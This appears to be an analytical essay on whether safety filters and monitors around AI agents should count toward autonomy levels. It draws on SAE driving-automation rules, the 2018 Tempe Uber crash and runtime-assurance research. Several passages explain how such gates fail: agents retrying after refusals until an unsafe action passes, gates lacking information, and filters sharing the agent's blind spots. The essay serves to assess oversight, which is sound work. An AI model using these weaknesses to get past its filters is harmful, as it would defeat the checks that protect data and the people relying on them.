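Whether the setting or the filter is credited with reducing approvals, an agent in auto mode acts without approvals it would have needed in manual mode, and a scale based on the user's role has to account for that. A scale with broad levels may not capture the difference. Feng and colleagues' L4 covers both agents that consult the user about consequential actions and agents that consult the user only when stuck, so it could include both modes. Developers may also find such roles hard to apply. When Wu and colleagues tested Feng and colleagues' five roles in a pilot survey, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, and the team replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

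The accounts differ in what they allow a company to claim. A company that adds a classifier to manual mode can truthfully say that the filter does not affect the agent's autonomy level. The same statement would be misleading about Anthropic's change of 14 August 2026, which made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic justified the change with its tests of the classifier. Subscribers who had never chosen a permission setting were responsible for approving commands before the change, but not in new sessions after it.

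## What becomes of emergency intervention when no human is driving

SAE excludes automatic emergency braking (AEB) from its driving automation levels because a brief intervention leaves the driver's role unchanged. That reason cannot apply to a driverless shuttle. SAE counts the shuttle's emergency braking as part of its automated driving system (ADS), and therefore as part of what its level describes.

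### Why crash avoidance belongs to the automated system

In clause 8.12 of the 2021 edition, SAE International treats the crash avoidance features on cars that people drive as subsumed by an ADS, which performs the complete driving task. Under clause 8.13, AEB is not a standalone feature on a vehicle that only an ADS drives. Such a vehicle still brakes hard when a child runs into the road, but the ADS does the braking. SAE International still makes crash avoidance part of the ADS at Levels 3 to 5 in its 2026 scope statement.

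SAE J3016 defines the driving task to include detecting and responding to objects and events, however urgent. Its note on the normal operation of an automated driving system (ADS) includes responses that are "safety- and time-critical". At Level 0, the driver is responsible for emergency stops, with automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a backup, but a Level 4 system must make those stops itself to perform the complete driving task.

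The same 2.5 seconds of braking therefore has no J3016 level when AEB performs it, but is part of Level 4 automation when a Level 4 ADS does. The ADS brakes as part of the sustained task of driving the car, whereas AEB only performs the stop.

SAE allows vehicles at any level to carry active safety systems, so a car could have a Level 4 system and a separate AEB that stays active while the Level 4 system drives. This arrangement fits neither clause well, because the AEB would be neither part of the ADS nor a backup for a human driver. SAE would presumably class it with the vehicle's other systems and ignore it when assigning the level.

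### When the automated system stops working

An ADS can still act after some faults. If a Level 4 system loses a computing module, for example, it can switch to a spare and perform the fallback, which counts towards its level of automation. But if the main power supply fails and then the backup fails too, the ADS can no longer steer the car, and a simpler system has to stop the car where it is.

This last resort is the failure mitigation strategy, which SAE defines as "a vehicle function (not an ADS function)". Clause 8.6 excludes it from the taxonomy because the ADS is no longer driving.

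| Situation | What stops the car | Part of the level? |
|---|---|---|
| A person is driving and a child runs out | AEB, if the driver does not brake | No |
| A Level 4 system is driving and a child runs out | The ADS, as normal driving | Yes |
| A Level 4 system loses a computing module | The ADS, as fallback | Yes |
| A Level 4 system loses its main and backup power | The failure mitigation strategy | No |
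| A Level 3 user ignores a request to take over | The failure mitigation strategy | No |

AI agents can have a similar safeguard, such as a watchdog program that freezes an agent's accounts if the agent crashes or stops reporting. By SAE's reasoning, the watchdog would not count toward an autonomy level, because it acts after the agent has stopped working. That reason doesn't apply to a safety filter, which blocks actions while the agent is still working.

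### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own experimental ADS. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the system as intended to be Level 4. Uber did not yet trust it to drive unsupervised, so an operator sat behind the wheel.

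The car had three possible sources of an emergency stop: Volvo's AEB, Uber's ADS and the operator.

Volvo's AEB was off because it worked only when a person drove the car and shut down automatically when Uber's system took over. The two companies explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to choose between commands from two systems.

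Uber's engineers had limited how hard its ADS could brake (7 m/s², or 0.71 g) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 m/s³). If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the system braked up to its limits if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

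That left the worst emergencies to the operator. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over to prevent a collision. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, so she also had to log unusual events on a tablet.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
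| 5.6 | 44 mph | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 45 mph | The system switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system placed her fully in its path, could no longer steer around her, and began the one-second delay |
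| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator began to steer |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

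A rough calculation shows how much Uber's limits mattered. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 19.3 m/s. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking that hard at once would have stopped it in 19.3² / (2 × 9) = 20.7 m, just short of her. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8 m/s, or 18 mph. But the system needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, so even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

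Volvo simulated how its own AEB would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But a British test centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

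The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's AEB without fully replacing it had removed "a layer of safety redundancy". Uber later moved its radars to a different frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, and left the AEB on during automated driving. It also removed the one-second delay and let its own system brake hard to reduce the severity of an impact.

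Each of the original arrangements had a reason. Two systems that cannot share the brakes shouldn't both use them, and an experimental system will probably raise false alarms. But together the arrangements made the operator solely responsible for the emergencies that left the least time to react, after the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

The crash also shows the limits of SAE's rule. Crash avoidance is part of a Level 4 system by definition, and a test car keeps the level of its intended design. Uber's system could therefore count as Level 4 because it was meant to handle emergencies eventually, even though a person was responsible for the hardest stops on the evening of the crash.

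### Two ways to map an agent onto driving

Suppose a company's agent manages its cloud servers overnight, while the staff are asleep. It deletes unused storage, installs updates and resizes machines, making about 200 changes a night. A filter checks each change and blocks any that would destroy live data. The company advertises the agent as able to work unattended.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (June 2026) describes a gate for this kind of work and compares it with the safety systems that engineers put around the controllers of vehicles and other machines. The paper does not discuss autonomy levels. Whether a safety filter like this gate should count toward an agent's autonomy level depends on which part of a car the agent resembles.

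If the agent is like the driver, the filter is like AEB and stays outside the level. This analogy is fairly strong. The agent works all night, while the filter intervenes for a fraction of a second. The agent is also supposed to avoid destroying data whether or not a filter checks its changes, just as a driver is supposed to avoid pedestrians with or without AEB.

J3016 grades how much of the driving a machine has taken over from the driver. If the agent is the driver, a machine is doing all the driving at what SAE would call Level 0, and the scale has nothing left to measure. An agent autonomy scale is meant to grade the agent, so it cannot also use the agent as its baseline.

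SAE can also assume that the driver is competent, because licensing authorities test people before letting them drive and people drove for decades without AEB. The company has no comparable reason to assume that its agent is competent, and it may have added the filter because the agent is not.

If the agent is instead like an ADS, the filter is like the ADS's emergency braking and should count toward the agent's autonomy level. This comparison fits the overnight agent better, because the company claims that nobody needs to watch it. The level should cover everything that makes that claim true, including the filter.

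The comparison with safety filters is also imperfect, because an automated driving system that brakes for a child also decides what to do next, whereas a filter usually refuses an action and leaves the agent to find another. The filter may also come from a different company than the agent. If an agent's level always included the filter, the same agent could have different levels for two customers because one had installed a better filter, and its developer could not state a level for the agent alone.

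The overnight filter is perhaps most like Volvo's AEB on Uber's later test cars, because both are independent systems that guard another machine. J3016 gives little guidance on that arrangement, so settling the question requires some further test besides the analogy with driving.

### Removing the filter

One test is to ask whether the level the company claims would still be acceptable without the filter. If it would, the filter is a backstop and can be left out of the level, as automatic emergency braking is. If it wouldn't, the level depends on the filter, and a description that omits the filter is misleading.

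The test classifies emergency braking in cars correctly. A person can still drive a car after its AEB fails, so AEB doesn't count toward the car's level of automation. A Level 4 taxi that could no longer make emergency stops would need someone ready to brake, so emergency braking counts as part of its automation.

For the overnight agent, the answer depends on how often it makes mistakes. It proposes 200 changes a night, or 73,000 a year. Suppose one in 10,000 would destroy live data, the filter catches 95% of those, and the company will tolerate one such loss a year.

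| | Losses a year without the filter | Losses a year with the filter | Acceptable without the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One destructive change in 10,000 | 7.3 | 0.37 | No |
| One destructive change in 1,000,000 | 0.073 | 0.004 | Yes |

The first agent needs the filter to qualify for its level, while the second has the same filter only as a backstop. An autonomy scale therefore can't simply include or exclude all filters of a given type. Whether a filter is essential could also change when the developer releases a better model or the company gives the agent more dangerous work.

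The test also applies to filters that approve actions in a user's place. Without its classifier, Claude Code's auto mode would be close to bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. By that advice, auto mode fails the test on an ordinary developer's computer.

SAE might object that the test confuses autonomy with safety. Its levels describe how work is divided between human and system, so a dangerous Level 4 system is still Level 4 if its engineers designed it to be one. On this view, removing the filter makes the overnight agent a bad product but not a less autonomous one, because the staff are asleep with or without the filter.

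This objection is right about agents that a company runs unattended regardless of the consequences. But the two ideas are harder to separate under the new descriptor for Level 4, which describes automated driving "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". If the agent would need a human to mitigate risk without the filter in place, it would not meet the equivalent description on its own. This is only a partial answer, because the descriptors are not definitions.

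The test also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company that wants a simple label has an incentive to set that level high. It can also misclassify filters that overlap. If two filters catch the same mistakes, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test classes both as backstops even though the agent would be unacceptable with neither. An assessor would have to remove them together. The NTSB reasoned similarly about the Tempe crash, holding that the effect of losing one safety layer depends on which others exist and how capable they are.

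### Independent safety layers

Control engineers have a different reason for keeping the filter out of the autonomy level. They often want to assess a safety layer separately from the system it checks, because the layer may be simple enough to verify even when the system is not. This is called runtime assurance. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes the approach's central idea as separating an advanced, uncertain decision-maker from an independent mechanism that keeps the operation safe.

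The standard example is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way to upgrade software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. Factories left improvements unused because a bug in new control software could stop production. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote did not solve the problem, because the old version outvoted the new one if engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, and a bug in the new version could bring down the system if they upgraded a majority.

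Simplex uses a monitor, rather than a vote, to choose between controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two controllers: a high-performance one that nobody has shown to be safe, and a simple, safe one. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and the monitor switches to the simple one when its checks indicate that continuing would be unsafe.

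Nuclear engineers go further and keep safety systems physically apart from control systems. Canadian regulations require this, according to Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. At the Darlington plant in Ontario, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands. Verification gets disproportionately harder as software grows, so engineers can check the safety software with mathematical methods that would be impractical for the control software or for the two combined.

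The same argument appeals to anyone working with AI agents, because developers replace models every few months. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, set out when it holds. They call the system that proposes actions the generator and the filter that checks them the gate. Under their conditions, the chance that the whole system ever breaks its safety rules is limited by:

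*P*(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*

- Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the situation is ever wrong.
- *ε*ₜ is the chance that, at step *t*, the gate's calculation allows an action that is not safe in every situation the estimate leaves open. Σ adds these chances over all the steps.
- *η* is the remaining chance that the safety case made at the design stage fails.

No term refers to the generator, so a developer could replace the model halfway through a task, even with a hostile one, without changing the limit. With a worse generator, the filter would just refuse more proposals. If this were true of the overnight agent, an assessor could certify the filter once and ignore the agent.

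The conditions are demanding, however. The generator must be able to act only through the gate. A separately certified fallback must be ready to take over when the gate rejects a proposal. The gate must also define a set of allowed actions that contains no unsafe ones, which is a much stricter requirement than correctly classifying most of the proposals it receives.

The last condition matters because agents try again after a refusal. Suppose a filter tests each proposed action separately and allows 5% of the unsafe ones. If its errors are independent and the agent proposes *k* different unsafe actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. This is true even if the agent isn't trying to defeat the filter. A filter's error rate on single actions is therefore a poor measure of its reliability with a persistent agent, and an assessor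 would also need to know how that agent responds to a refusal.

Wan and colleagues also prove that no gate can make up for information it doesn't have. Suppose that an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let *α* be the chance that the gate allows it when it is unsafe, *β* the chance that the gate blocks it when it is safe, and *δ* a measure of how different the two situations look to the gate, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). Then:

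*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

If safe and unsafe situations look identical to a gate, and it blocks only 10% of the safe actions, it must allow at least 90% of the unsafe ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, Codex's checker blocked 10% of permitted actions and approved 93% of forbidden ones, usually without information that would reveal the rule. The test only loosely matches the identical case, because the permitted and forbidden actions differed.

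Filters for AI agents usually fall short of these conditions. Engineers can write down which speeds are safe for a robot approaching a shelf, but few could list every safe change to a company's servers. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, the gate strictly enforces its approval procedure, but its judgement of what a change means "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent". The overnight agent may also lack a safe fallback. Doing nothing is usually safe, but not if the filter blocks the second half of a database move after the first half has finished.

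Independence is hard to achieve too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to faults that several learned components share. If the overnight agent and its filter run on similar models, the filter may misjudge the same changes as the agent. A filter that catches 95% of destructive changes in general might catch only half of this agent's, which would raise the expected losses from 0.37 a year to 3.65. An assessor would have to test the two together to find that out.

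Even a perfect independent layer would support only part of the objection, because it would justify a separate safety assessment without showing that the agent's level is independent of the layer. In a Simplex system, the high-performance controller can be in charge only because the monitor and the safe controller are there. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of such a layer as constraining the "operational authority" of a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. Without the layer, nobody should let that controller run the plant, so the controller fails the removal test by design. The stronger the case for certifying the filter instead of the agent, the more the agent's permission to work unattended depends on the filter.
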